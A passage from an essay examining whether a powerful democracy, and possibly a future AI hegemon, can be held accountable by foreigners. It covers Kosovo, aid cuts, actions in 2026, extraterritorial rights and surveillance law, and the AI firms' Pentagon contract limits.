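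Americans did become warier of wars like this one, as Wohlforth had hoped. When the Syrian government used nerve gas on civilians in 2013, the British Parliament rejected military action, and Obama asked Congress for permission instead of striking at once. Facing probable defeat there, he accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Americans were cautious mostly because they were concerned about another costly war, and Syrians disagreed about whether this caution helped them.

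### Kosovo in 1999

Defenders of American power can point to Kosovo, then a province of Serbia with a large Albanian majority. Serbian forces fighting an Albanian insurgency had driven several hundred thousand people from their homes by late 1998. After peace talks failed, NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, until its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdrew his forces. The United States had little to gain economically, and the people it was helping could not vote in American elections.

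Serbian forces responded to the bombing by expelling about 850,000 Albanians, most of whom returned within weeks of the war's end. According to Human Rights Watch, NATO bombs killed around 500 civilians. After the Serbian withdrawal, perhaps 200,000 Serbs and Roma fled Albanian reprisals. Kosovo has since become an independent democracy whose Albanian majority is strongly pro-American, so most of its people presumably think the intervention was worth it.

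NATO intervened in Kosovo without the Security Council's approval because Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution authorizing force. An independent international commission later called the war illegal but legitimate. Kosovo is an awkward case for anyone who wants international institutions to restrain a hegemon, because a rule strict enough to stop the invasion of Iraq would probably have stopped this intervention too.

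Congress did not control the decision either. On 28 April 1999 a resolution to authorise the air campaign failed in the House of Representatives on a 213 to 213 tie, and the bombing continued. Allied governments had more influence because NATO needed their cooperation, and some blocked attacks on particular targets in Belgrade.

Foreigners' ability to punish American mistakes depended on which country they came from. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had relied on out-of-date information, as the military later did in Minab. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and $28 million for the building. Serbian civilians received nothing comparable. Unlike Serbia, China was a nuclear power with a seat on the Security Council.

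NATO lost no one in combat during the campaign, partly because its pilots usually flew high enough to avoid Serbian missiles. Kosovo is good evidence that a democracy will use force to help strangers when the risk to its own soldiers is low. Five years earlier, the United States had resisted even strengthening the UN force in Rwanda while extremists there killed more than half a million people. If AI made rescue less risky for soldiers, an AI hegemon might respond to more cases like Rwanda, but it would still choose which ones.

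### Health aid, and what happened when it stopped

PEPFAR, the HIV programme that Bush launched in the year he invaded Iraq, is the best evidence that a powerful democracy can do great good for people it does not answer to. By 2024 it was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people, and no autocracy has run a foreign health programme on this scale. The State Department credits PEPFAR with saving about 26 million lives. That total comes from models, but independent research also found a large effect. A 2012 study led by Eran Bendavid compared adult death rates in nine African countries on which PEPFAR concentrated with those in 18 others, and estimated that the programme had prevented about 740,000 deaths in the nine between 2004 and 2008.

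The cost was about a tenth of one per cent of federal spending. Support came from both parties and from evangelical Christians. Evangelical votes mattered to Republicans, much as Dissenters' votes had mattered to British politicians during the campaign against the slave trade.

#### How the administration cut aid

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause on foreign development aid. Four days later the State Department told most funded organisations to stop work. It soon issued waivers for life-saving aid, including HIV treatment, but many clinics had already lost staff, and payments often failed to arrive. Elon Musk, who held no elected office, led the effort to dismantle USAID, the main American aid agency. By March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had cancelled 83 per cent of its programmes, and in July the agency closed.

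Rubio argued that much of the spending did not serve American interests, that it encouraged dependence, and that other rich countries should do more. Few people think the United States must fund other countries' clinics forever, and some recipient governments had spent very little on health because donors would pay for it. But those are reasons to hand programmes over gradually, and the abrupt halt left patients and governments no time to prepare.

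American institutions restored some of the money. In March 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place an order that the government pay for completed work. In July, Republican senators helped remove a $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a package of spending cancellations. In early 2026 Congress approved about $9.4 billion for global health, far more than the administration had requested. American organisations with contracts and grants, not patients, brought the court cases.

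American voters knew little about what was at stake. In a 2025 survey by KFF, an American health research organisation, people guessed on average that foreign aid took up about a quarter of the federal budget, when the real share was about 1 per cent. Mill saw much the same problem with British opinion on India.

#### How many people have died

The most widely quoted forecast appeared in *The Lancet* in July 2025. It compared death rates in countries with different amounts of USAID funding and projected about 14 million extra deaths by 2030 (with a range of roughly 8 to 20 million). This is probably too high, because the forecast assumed that deep cuts would last and that nobody would replace the money. It also estimated that USAID had prevented almost 92 million deaths over 21 years, which some economists find implausible.

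Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, looked instead at which programmes had lost money. They estimated that the cuts may have caused between 500,000 and 1 million deaths in 2025. The Gates Foundation projected that deaths of children under five would rise that year by about 200,000, to 4.8 million, after falling for most of this century. A 2026 study in *The Lancet Global Health* projected that cuts by all donors, not only the United States, would lead to at least 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if recent trends continued.

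All of these figures come from models. Many of the affected countries do not register most deaths, and the administration ended funding for the household surveys that researchers use to estimate mortality. The toll for 2025 was probably in the hundreds of thousands, but nobody can give a precise number. Even the low end of Kenny and Sandefur's range is more than three times the number of violent deaths that the WHO survey found in the first three years of the Iraq war.

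#### What recipients could do

Governments that had relied on American aid could do little except look for other money. Nigeria added about $200 million to its health budget within weeks, but poorer countries could not do the same. None of them could penalize the United States for stopping the aid.

The administration then offered new agreements under which recipients would spend more of their own money and share health data. A Kenyan court suspended the data-sharing part of Kenya's agreement in December 2025, and Zimbabwe withdrew from talks in February 2026, partly over similar demands. These countries could refuse the terms, but they would lose money for medicine if they did.

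### Venezuela, Greenland and Iran in 2026

By 2026 the United States had a serious rival again. China had the world's second-largest economy, and in 2025 its restrictions on rare-earth exports had helped persuade Trump to lower tariffs. Rubio had called unipolarity "an anomaly" that would eventually end, but *The Unipolar Delusion* (Gvalia and Lebanidze, 2026) argues that Washington still acts as if nobody could challenge it. American conduct in 2026 is therefore only a partial test of what a state does without an equal. However, China did not offer to defend Venezuela or Iran, so both were in roughly the position Monteiro describes, defying the strongest state without a protector.

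#### The capture of Venezuela's president

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and took them to the United States for trial. The raid lasted less than two and a half hours. It killed dozens of Venezuelan and Cuban security personnel and at least two civilians, and no Americans died.

The administration's defenders had a reasonable case against Maduro. He had almost certainly stolen the 2024 election. The opposition published tally sheets showing its candidate had won about two-thirds of the vote. American prosecutors had charged Maduro with drug trafficking in 2020. His government had tortured opponents, and millions of Venezuelans had left the country.

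But Trump did not put the winners of that election in power. He said that the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, lacked the support to govern, and he worked with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president. Her government opened the oil industry to private companies and accepted extensive American control over its finances and foreign policy. This is close to what Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would predict, because a ruler who depends on Washington is easier for it to deal with than one who depends on voters. Working with Rodríguez may also have avoided a fight with the army. Her government had released 621 political prisoners by early March and began talks with the opposition in August, but in December Venezuelans were still waiting for a free presidential election.

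Downes and Monten found that only 3 of 28 American attempts at regime change produced a lasting democracy, according to the Cato Institute.

Congress came close to limiting further action. On 8 January five Republican senators helped advance a resolution against more military force in Venezuela. Trump attacked them publicly, Rubio gave assurances that no American troops were in the country, and two of the five changed their minds. The vice-president then broke a tie to defeat the measure. A similar resolution failed in the House on a tied vote. Many governments in Latin America, Africa and Asia condemned the raid, but most NATO members supported it or avoided criticising it. Trump did cancel a second wave of attacks, saying that Venezuela was cooperating.

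#### The pressure on Greenland

Greenland, which has about 57,000 people, had much better protection because it is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO member. Trump wanted to own it and insisted that this was a matter of national security (Sutherland, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, 2026). The concern had some basis, because Greenland lies under the shortest missile routes between Russia and the United States. But a 1951 treaty already let American forces operate there.

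In January 2026 Trump refused to rule out taking Greenland by force and threatened tariffs on European countries that supported Denmark. Denmark and several allies sent soldiers to the island, officially for an exercise, so that an invasion would mean fighting NATO members. The European Parliament suspended work on a trade agreement, and European governments discussed retaliation. Share prices fell sharply. Politicians from both American parties objected, and only 8 per cent of Americans in a YouGov poll supported an invasion. On 21 January Trump ruled out force and dropped the tariff threat.

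Many checks operated at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Unlike Greenland, Venezuela had no backing from rich allies, and the American public was far less united about it. Greenlanders were also fortunate that their defenders could hurt the American economy.

The pressure still got Trump part of what he wanted. The agreement he signed with the leaders of Denmark and Greenland on 22 September gave the United States two new defence areas. According to Großwald's *United States, Denmark and Greenland Sign the 1951 Defence Agreement's Amendment* (2026), the deal also bars non-NATO military installations and has no end date. The Brussels Times' *Denmark, Greenland and US sign security agreement* (2026) adds that Greenland would stay in NATO even if it became independent, which limits a choice future Greenlanders might have wanted to make themselves.

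In the preamble to the official text of the agreement, on the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' website, the three governments reaffirm Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination. But Trump claimed permanent control over Greenland's security, according to The Irish Times' *US to build ‘major military bases’ in Greenland* (2026). Denmark and Greenland consented to the agreement, but after months of threats.

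#### The decision to attack Iran

Trump had plenty of expert advice before he went to war with Iran on 28 February. ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a meeting a few days earlier with Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. She warned that killing Iran's supreme leader might bring a more extreme government to power, and that Iran would probably try to close the Strait of Hormuz and attack American forces. Military leaders warned about casualties and weapons stocks. Senior aides and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that Iran was at its weakest in decades, which made this a rare chance to end its nuclear programme.

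There were serious reasons to worry about Iran. It had a hidden stock of highly enriched uranium and had refused to let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in 2025. It armed militias across the region, and in January its security forces had killed thousands of protesters. But it had no nuclear weapon, and American intelligence did not expect it to have missiles that could reach the United States before 2035.

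In this case, democratic institutions gave accurate warnings, but the president was free to ignore them. Congress had not authorised the war, and Iranians had no say over either government's decisions. According to ynet, the fighting had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members by August.

Congress objected more strongly than it had over Venezuela. The House voted in early June to halt the war, and the Senate agreed on 23 June by 50 votes to 48 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*). CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* called it the first such measure on Iran to pass both chambers. But it was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature and, as The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026) explained, lacks the force of law. Trump called the vote "meaningless"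 (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Rebuking Trump, US Senate joins House in vote to end Iran war*).

The United States and Iran had signed a memorandum to end the war a few days before the Senate vote, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reported that the House passed another resolution in July while the Senate rejected a similar one. Arab News' *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) reported that the House voted 220 to 204 in September to end the war, and that a veto was likely if the measure reached Trump. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so the House would have needed 63 more votes with the same turnout.

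Iran's power probably changed American policy more than these votes did. Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which raised fuel prices around the world. By August Trump was considering declaring victory if the strait reopened, even without the nuclear agreement he had originally wanted. The disruption put pressure on the United States, but it also raised food and fuel prices for people in many poor countries, who had no part in the war.

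The approaching midterm elections may also have helped. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump blocked Netanyahu's planned October offensive against Iran* describes an Israeli plan to attack civilian infrastructure, nuclear sites and government targets over several days, starting on the weekend of 10 October. Trump reportedly opposed it. If he did so because of the elections, American voters protected Iranian civilians, perhaps unintentionally, and that protection would have been weaker after the vote.

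The Democrats' victory in November will not be enough to end the war. Anderson (2026) explains in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will lack the votes to overcome delaying tactics in the Senate and will fall far short of the number needed to override a veto. Their best chance is to attach limits on the war to a bill that Trump needs, and even then they will probably need some Republican support.

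## What legal protection people abroad have

Majorities in both houses of Congress voted to end the Iran war, but it continued. Courts can sometimes hold a government to account when voters and legislators cannot, because one person with a good case can win even if the rest of the country does not care. Legal accountability is one of the seven accountability mechanisms that Grant and Keohane identify in world politics. If people abroad could sue the American government and win, they would have a sanction that did not depend on anybody's sympathy. They usually can't, although some democracies have chosen to give foreigners more legal protection.

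### How far the American constitution reaches

Four Supreme Court cases set out most of the American position. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American agents were holding a Mexican man in California on suspicion of drug trafficking. They worked with Mexican police to search his homes in Mexico without an American warrant. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches did not apply because the amendment protects "the people", which it took to mean members of the American national community and others with substantial ties to it.

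The exception is *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). The U.S. military had held Lakhdar Boumediene, an aid worker arrested in Bosnia, at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba since 2002. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that he and other foreign detainees there could challenge their imprisonment before a judge, because the United States completely controlled the base even though it was formally Cuban territory. A judge then found the evidence against Boumediene too weak to justify holding him, and he went free in 2009.

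In 2010 a Border Patrol agent standing in Texas shot and killed Sergio Hernández, a 15-year-old a few yards away in Mexico. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the boy's parents could not sue the agent for damages. The majority reasoned that the case touched on foreign relations and border security, and that Congress had never authorised such a claim.

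In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the US constitution, except in places under complete American control, such as Guantánamo. The case concerned a rule that groups receiving money from PEPFAR, the American program against HIV/AIDS abroad, must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court had freed American groups from this rule in 2013 on free speech grounds, but it refused to do the same for their foreign affiliates.

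That exception would probably not help people living under an AI hegemon. Even if the hegemon could disable any country's power grid, the local government would still run the police and the prisons, and an American judge would be unlikely to treat the place as American territory. Lower courts have already read *Boumediene* narrowly. In 2010 an appeals court refused to extend it to foreigners held at Bagram, an American air base in Afghanistan, partly because Bagram was in a war zone. The men said they had been captured outside Afghanistan and taken to Bagram. Under that ruling, a government can affect a prisoner's rights by choosing where to hold him.

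The Hernández case raises a separate problem, which is that a right is worth much less if nobody can enforce it. The Court ruled that the boy's parents could not claim damages even if the constitution protected him, a question it left undecided. American prosecutors had already declined to charge the agent, and the United States refused to send him to Mexico for trial.

There are serious arguments for the American position. Soldiers cannot ask for a warrant before searching a house in enemy territory, and judges know little about wars or diplomacy. Congress can also protect foreigners by statute. After Abu Ghraib, it banned cruel treatment of anyone in American custody, regardless of nationality or location.

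Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Verdugo-Urquidez*, argued that a government that punishes foreigners for breaking its laws should obey its own constitution when it investigates them. His argument resembles the all-subjected principle because it would give rights only to people the American government coerces.

### The Iraqis who sued a contractor

Some foreigners have won in American courts by suing someone other than the government. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in the United States for serious violations of international law. In 2008 former Abu Ghraib detainees used it to sue CACI, a Virginia company that had supplied civilian interrogators to the prison. They argued that its employees had conspired with soldiers to abuse prisoners before questioning.

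CACI denied this and repeatedly asked the courts to dismiss the case. Judges did so several times, but appeals judges revived it. The first jury failed to agree in the spring of 2024. That November a second jury awarded $14 million each to three men (a school principal, a journalist and a fruit seller), or $42 million in total. CACI appealed, arguing among other things that the statute did not apply to events in Iraq.

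It is impressive that a jury of Americans ordered an American company to pay Iraqis for torture in an American war. But the verdict came 16 years after the men sued and 20 years after the abuse. The men were also unusually well placed to sue, because the company was American, its managers were in Virginia, and the military had investigated the abuse and left a detailed record. The Supreme Court has narrowed the statute since the case began, so people with weaker links to the United States would struggle to use it.

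The men sued a contractor because the government is largely immune from claims for damages over its wars. An AI company that supplied a military might face similar claims, but the people suing would probably have to show that it took part in the abuse, not just that it sold the software.

### Whom surveillance law protects

To wiretap an American for intelligence purposes, the government usually has to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, removed this requirement for foreigners believed to be abroad. The court reviewed the government's general procedures about once a year instead of each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Officials could then order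 American communications companies to help collect targets' messages. In 2024 the programme had nearly 292,000 targets.

The collection also includes messages Americans send to people abroad, and almost all the controversy in Washington is about those messages. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes two court rulings, in 2019 and 2024, that supported requiring a warrant to search the collection for an American's messages, though the surveillance court disagreed. After *Verdugo-Urquidez*, a foreigner abroad has little basis for making the same claim in court.

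#### How the law lapsed

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewing it had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. House Democratic leaders said they could not vote for renewal without reforms to protect national security and "the constitutional privacy rights of Americans" (Axios, *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline*, 2026).

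Existing court orders let collection under Section 702 continue until 17 March 2027. If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need a court order for each target whose messages it collects from companies in the United States, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Foreigners would gain much more protection, although the change would result from an argument about how the program affects Americans. It would not stop spying done entirely abroad, which Section 702 never governed.

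The gain may also never arrive. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to do so through the annual defence bill. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order that would fill the gap if necessary. The court's latest ruling on the programme, from March, is still secret, so the public may have to judge the renewal without it. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a lawsuit to make the government publish the ruling.

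#### What Europeans obtained in 2022

Europeans gained some protection because American companies needed their data. In 2015 and 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, after challenges by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. It found that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. President Biden issued the *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) to make a third agreement possible.

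Under the order, agencies may intercept communications only when this is necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it, and they must weigh everyone's privacy, whatever their nationality. They may not spy to suppress dissent or to give American companies a commercial advantage. They may keep a foreigner's personal information only if they could keep similar information about an American. These limits protect people in every country, but the president can add to the list of permitted purposes, and can keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

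The order also led to a Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department, which can order agencies to correct violations. The court is open only to people from places the attorney general has approved, namely the European Union and a few other European countries. It does not tell them whether anyone spied on them. By May 2026 people had filed only two complaints, according to *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026).

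A European and a Nigerian are therefore in different positions, and neither has the protection of an American.

| | American | Person in the EU | Person in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the government need an individual court order to target them? | Usually | No, while the Section 702 orders last | No, while the Section 702 orders last |
| Does the 2022 order limit what agencies may do? | Yes, in addition to the constitution | Yes | Yes |
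| Where can they complain? | Ordinary courts, though secrecy makes this difficult | The Data Protection Review Court | No equivalent body |
| Could a president remove their main protection alone? | No | Yes | Yes |

The order and the agreement that depends on it were still in force in late 2026, but both looked fragile. In early 2025 the Trump administration removed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors how agencies carry out the order. A judge ordered two of them reinstated, but an appeals court suspended that decision (Clifford Chance, *Transatlantic Data Transfers*, 2025). In 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member without cause. Schrems's organisation, noyb, argues that the ruling's reasoning casts doubt on the independence of the review court and the oversight board, according to DAC Beachcroft.

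Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides said the ruling does not threaten the agreement. The European Commission's representative added that the ruling mainly affects the commercial part, not government access to data. A lower European court also upheld the agreement in September 2025, although according to the National Law Review, the court seems to have considered American law only as it stood in 2023. The French politician Philippe Latombe has appealed. He says "a European citizen will have fewer rights than an American citizen". Schrems is preparing another challenge. He told an audience in Washington in March that laws are made "for when things go bad", not for times when everyone gets along.

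The episode is a good example of outsiders making a powerful democracy change its rules. It worked because European courts were willing to block something American companies needed. Nigerians benefited from the general limits but had no comparable way to get a place to complain.

### Germany's wider view of rights

In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution binds every German authority wherever it acts. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, therefore has to respect the privacy of communications and the freedom of the press even when it spies on foreigners in other countries. Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders had challenged a law that let the BND monitor foreigners' communications abroad with few restrictions.

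The court allowed foreign surveillance to continue but required clearer limits, better protection for journalists and lawyers, and independent supervision. It gave parliament until the end of 2021 to change the law. Parliament created a control council, which includes former judges and must approve important surveillance measures. German citizens still have stronger protection than foreigners, but foreigners were able to force a German spy agency to change how it worked by going to a German court.

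Germany may have been more willing to bind itself because the BND relies on its allies, above all the United States, for much of its intelligence. Germany can accept limits and still benefit from a partner that has fewer, while the strongest state can't rely on others in this way. That does not mean the same rules would be unworkable in a more powerful country. The BND still spies on foreigners, and the American order of 2022 uses the same ideas of necessity and proportionality.

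#### The drone strike in Khashamer

A later case tested how far German law protects people abroad from attacks by another country. In August 2012 an American drone strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had recently preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. Their relatives sued in the United States, where an appeals court ruled in 2017 that judges could not second-guess the president's decision to carry out a strike. One of the judges agreed that the law required this result but called congressional oversight of drone strikes a joke.

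The family also sued in Germany, because the signals that control American drones over Yemen pass through the American air base at Ramstein. Pilots in the United States cannot steer the drones directly because of the earth's curvature, so they need the relay station at Ramstein, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). A regional appeals court ordered the German government to ensure that the use of Ramstein complied with international law, but a higher court overturned the order.

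On 15 July 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint. It accepted that Germany has a general duty to protect basic human rights and the core rules of international humanitarian law abroad. But according to AP's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025), Germany has a specific duty to act only if the case is linked closely enough to German state power and there is a serious danger that the other country will break international law systematically. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the judges found no such danger on the evidence from the lower courts, so they did not decide whether the relay station was a sufficient connection.

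The strikes could therefore continue. In *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supported the family, called this outcome a failure to send a strong signal. DW's *US drone war* (2025) focused more on the duty the court had recognised, which future claimants could use if they had evidence of systematic violations.

Both German rulings extend rights beyond Germany's borders, but the claimants won only against Germany's own spies. Enforcing the drone ruling against the government would have meant confronting an ally that Germany depends on for its defence. Courts in other countries may therefore be least useful to foreigners when the hegemon is responsible. Foreigners then depend heavily on the hegemon's own courts, as the American case about the same strike shows.

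American judges or legislators could still choose something closer to the German approach. A democracy's constitution can protect people outside its borders, and a democracy can give foreigners rights in court without giving them the vote.

### The limits proposed for AI

Most proposals for restraining AI in a democracy have kept the American distinction. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He draws a bright line against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Like the safeguards he wants to preserve, this line protects a democracy's own population. He also wants to help democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and the people in those countries would bear the consequences.

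In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a domestic ban on fully autonomous weapons that would cover the police as well as the military. He would also stop the government from buying data that Americans have given to private companies and using it for surveillance.

People have good reason to worry most about a government's power at home. A Kenyan has more to fear from a file held by the Kenyan police than from one held in Maryland, because the Kenyan police can arrest her. Limits on domestic abuse are worth having for foreigners' sake too, because a democracy that loses control of its security services will stop being a democracy, and foreigners would then lose whatever benefit its elections and newspapers had brought them.

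But this reasoning holds only if a foreign government can do little with what it knows. A hegemon with a decisive AI lead could use a complete record of a country's private conversations against people who never enter the United States. It could blackmail the country's politicians, place sanctions on activists or tell a friendly dictator whom to arrest.

Limits on domestic surveillance could also fail inside Amodei's proposed coalition, whose members would share AI-driven intelligence. If every member banned mass surveillance only of its own people, the bans would not prevent members from monitoring one another's populations and exchanging the results. Amodei does not suggest that they do this.

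Other parts of his proposals could protect foreigners. He wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, perhaps through a legal panel with an off switch. A weapon that refused unlawful orders would also be safer for people abroad, at least where American law or the law of war forbade the attack. He also thinks any person or organisation facing hostile government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's. That could be very useful to a foreigner challenging American sanctions. However, he suggests basing this access on rules such as due process and the right to a lawyer, which American courts have been reluctant to extend to people abroad.

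In his discussion of international norms in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI, mass propaganda and some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons should in some cases count as crimes against humanity. This category covers attacks on any civilian population, so it would protect both Nigerians and Americans against the United States. The proposal is the part of his essays most favourable to foreigners, and it is unfair to say he considered only Americans.

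He does not say which court would hear such a case. The International Criminal Court is the obvious candidate, but the United States is not a member and has imposed sanctions on its officials. An international ban on these abuses would give foreigners a clear standard and might shame some governments into respecting it, but an American president would have little reason to fear a trial.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked of the Pentagon

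In early 2026 the same distinction became part of a contract dispute. The American military was already using Claude, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement that February, Amodei said the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

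The surveillance exception did not cover foreigners, and the word "lawful" gave them little extra protection, because American law limits spying on them far less than spying on Americans. The weapons exception would have protected anyone an autonomous weapon might attack, including foreigners. But Amodei objected mainly that current AI was not reliable enough, and he accepted that autonomous weapons might prove important to national defence. Foreigners would therefore lose this protection once the company considered the technology reliable enough.

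The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to do either thing, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. This is a reasonable democratic argument, because Americans elect a president and a Congress to set limits on the armed forces and did not elect Anthropic. It is less persuasive to foreigners, who elected neither the US government nor Anthropic and may welcome any limit that works.

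After Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a California court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech in August, but an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, in September. Anthropic could ask American judges to protect its constitutional rights, but the foreigners whom its AI might help to monitor have no such rights to rely on.

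OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said that the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Critics thought the published wording was too loose, and within days the company announced an amendment saying that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including by buying commercial data about them. Under the agreement, the system would also not independently direct an autonomous weapon where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so the limit on weapons depends partly on the Pentagon's own restraint.

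OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the system without a further agreement. This exclusion may have protected foreigners more than anything else in the contract, because spying on foreigners is those agencies' main job. But the two sides could end it at any time by signing a new agreement.

Many people outside the United States noticed that the wording left out foreigners. In online discussions of the dispute, some asked why mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values when the targets were Americans but acceptable when they were Canadians or Germans. Others thought this naive, arguing that every large country spies on foreigners and that no American company could sell software to the military on condition that it stop doing so. A company could hardly forbid all foreign intelligence work, but it could ask for a ban on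 mass surveillance of civilians in any country while allowing the military to target particular suspects, soldiers and officials. Foreigners would then depend on the company to notice a violation and be willing to lose the contract over it.

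## Which outside checks would survive a decisive AI lead

Powerful democracies have often restrained themselves because they needed something from other countries. For example, the US government accepted some limits on spying because American companies needed Europeans' data. A hegemon with a decisive AI lead might need much less from other countries, and foreigners would then lose this protection.

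### The seven mechanisms

Each of Grant and Keohane's seven accountability mechanisms has restrained a strong democracy at least once.

| Mechanism | A case in which it worked | What it depends on | After a decisive AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (superiors punish subordinates) | The CIA dismissed an officer after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Superiors who want to punish the mistake | Weaker, because machines would replace many of the subordinates |
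| Supervisory (one institution oversees another) | A World Trade Organization ruling helped end American steel tariffs in 2003 | Other countries' ability to retaliate | Much weaker |
| Fiscal (funders withhold money) | American financial pressure helped force Britain out of Egypt in 1956 | A need for other people's money | Probably gone |
| Legal (courts) | European rulings led to the American surveillance order of 2022 | Judges who control something the state needs, or a state that obeys its own judges | Weaker abroad, perhaps unchanged at home |
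| Market (investors and consumers) | Falling bond prices helped persuade President Trump to pause tariffs in 2025 | Investors who can put their money elsewhere | Weaker |
| Peer (other governments) | NATO allies blocked attacks on some targets in Belgrade | A need for their cooperation | Much weaker |
| Reputational (public opinion) | Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees after Abu Ghraib | Information, and voters or officials who care | The most likely to survive |

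The steel case illustrates how much these mechanisms depend on economic strength. President Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel in 2002. When the World Trade Organization ruled against him, the European Union prepared to tax about $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from states that mattered in the next presidential election, and Bush lifted the tariffs. A ruling in favour of a small country would have put much less pressure on him. Even without AI, the United States has since weakened this check by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges, and the organisation has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

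Investors have leverage over a government that borrows, as long as they have somewhere better to put their money. In April 2025 Trump announced high tariffs on most countries, investors sold American government bonds, and a week later he paused most of the tariffs. If the hegemon's economy were growing many times faster than any other, investors would be reluctant to pull their money out, whatever its government did.

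Reputation is the outside check that requires the least power, since newspapers and human rights groups can damage a hegemon's reputation without an army or a large market. AI might help them document abuses, unless the hegemon controlled the best tools for doing so. But criticism from abroad did not stop the invasion of Iraq, because enough Americans supported their president. Grant and Keohane think that ordinary bargaining generally constrains relatively powerful states more than any of their seven accountability mechanisms does. A government that needs another's help has to compromise, even if nobody has the right to judge it.

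### What happens when wars cost voters less

Grant and Keohane's list leaves out restraint by the hegemon's own citizens. Wars kill their relatives and raise their taxes, so they often turn against a war for reasons that have little to do with the foreigners it harms. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. Later researchers argued that voters tolerate casualties much better when they expect to win. In experiments by Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps, people supported a war less if a new tax would pay for it than if the government borrowed.

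#### The evidence from drones

Drones removed the danger to pilots, and the United States used them heavily. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, counted 57 American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, most of them by drones. It estimated that the strikes under Obama killed between 384 and 807 civilians. The government's estimate, which covered strikes only through 2015, was between 64 and 116.

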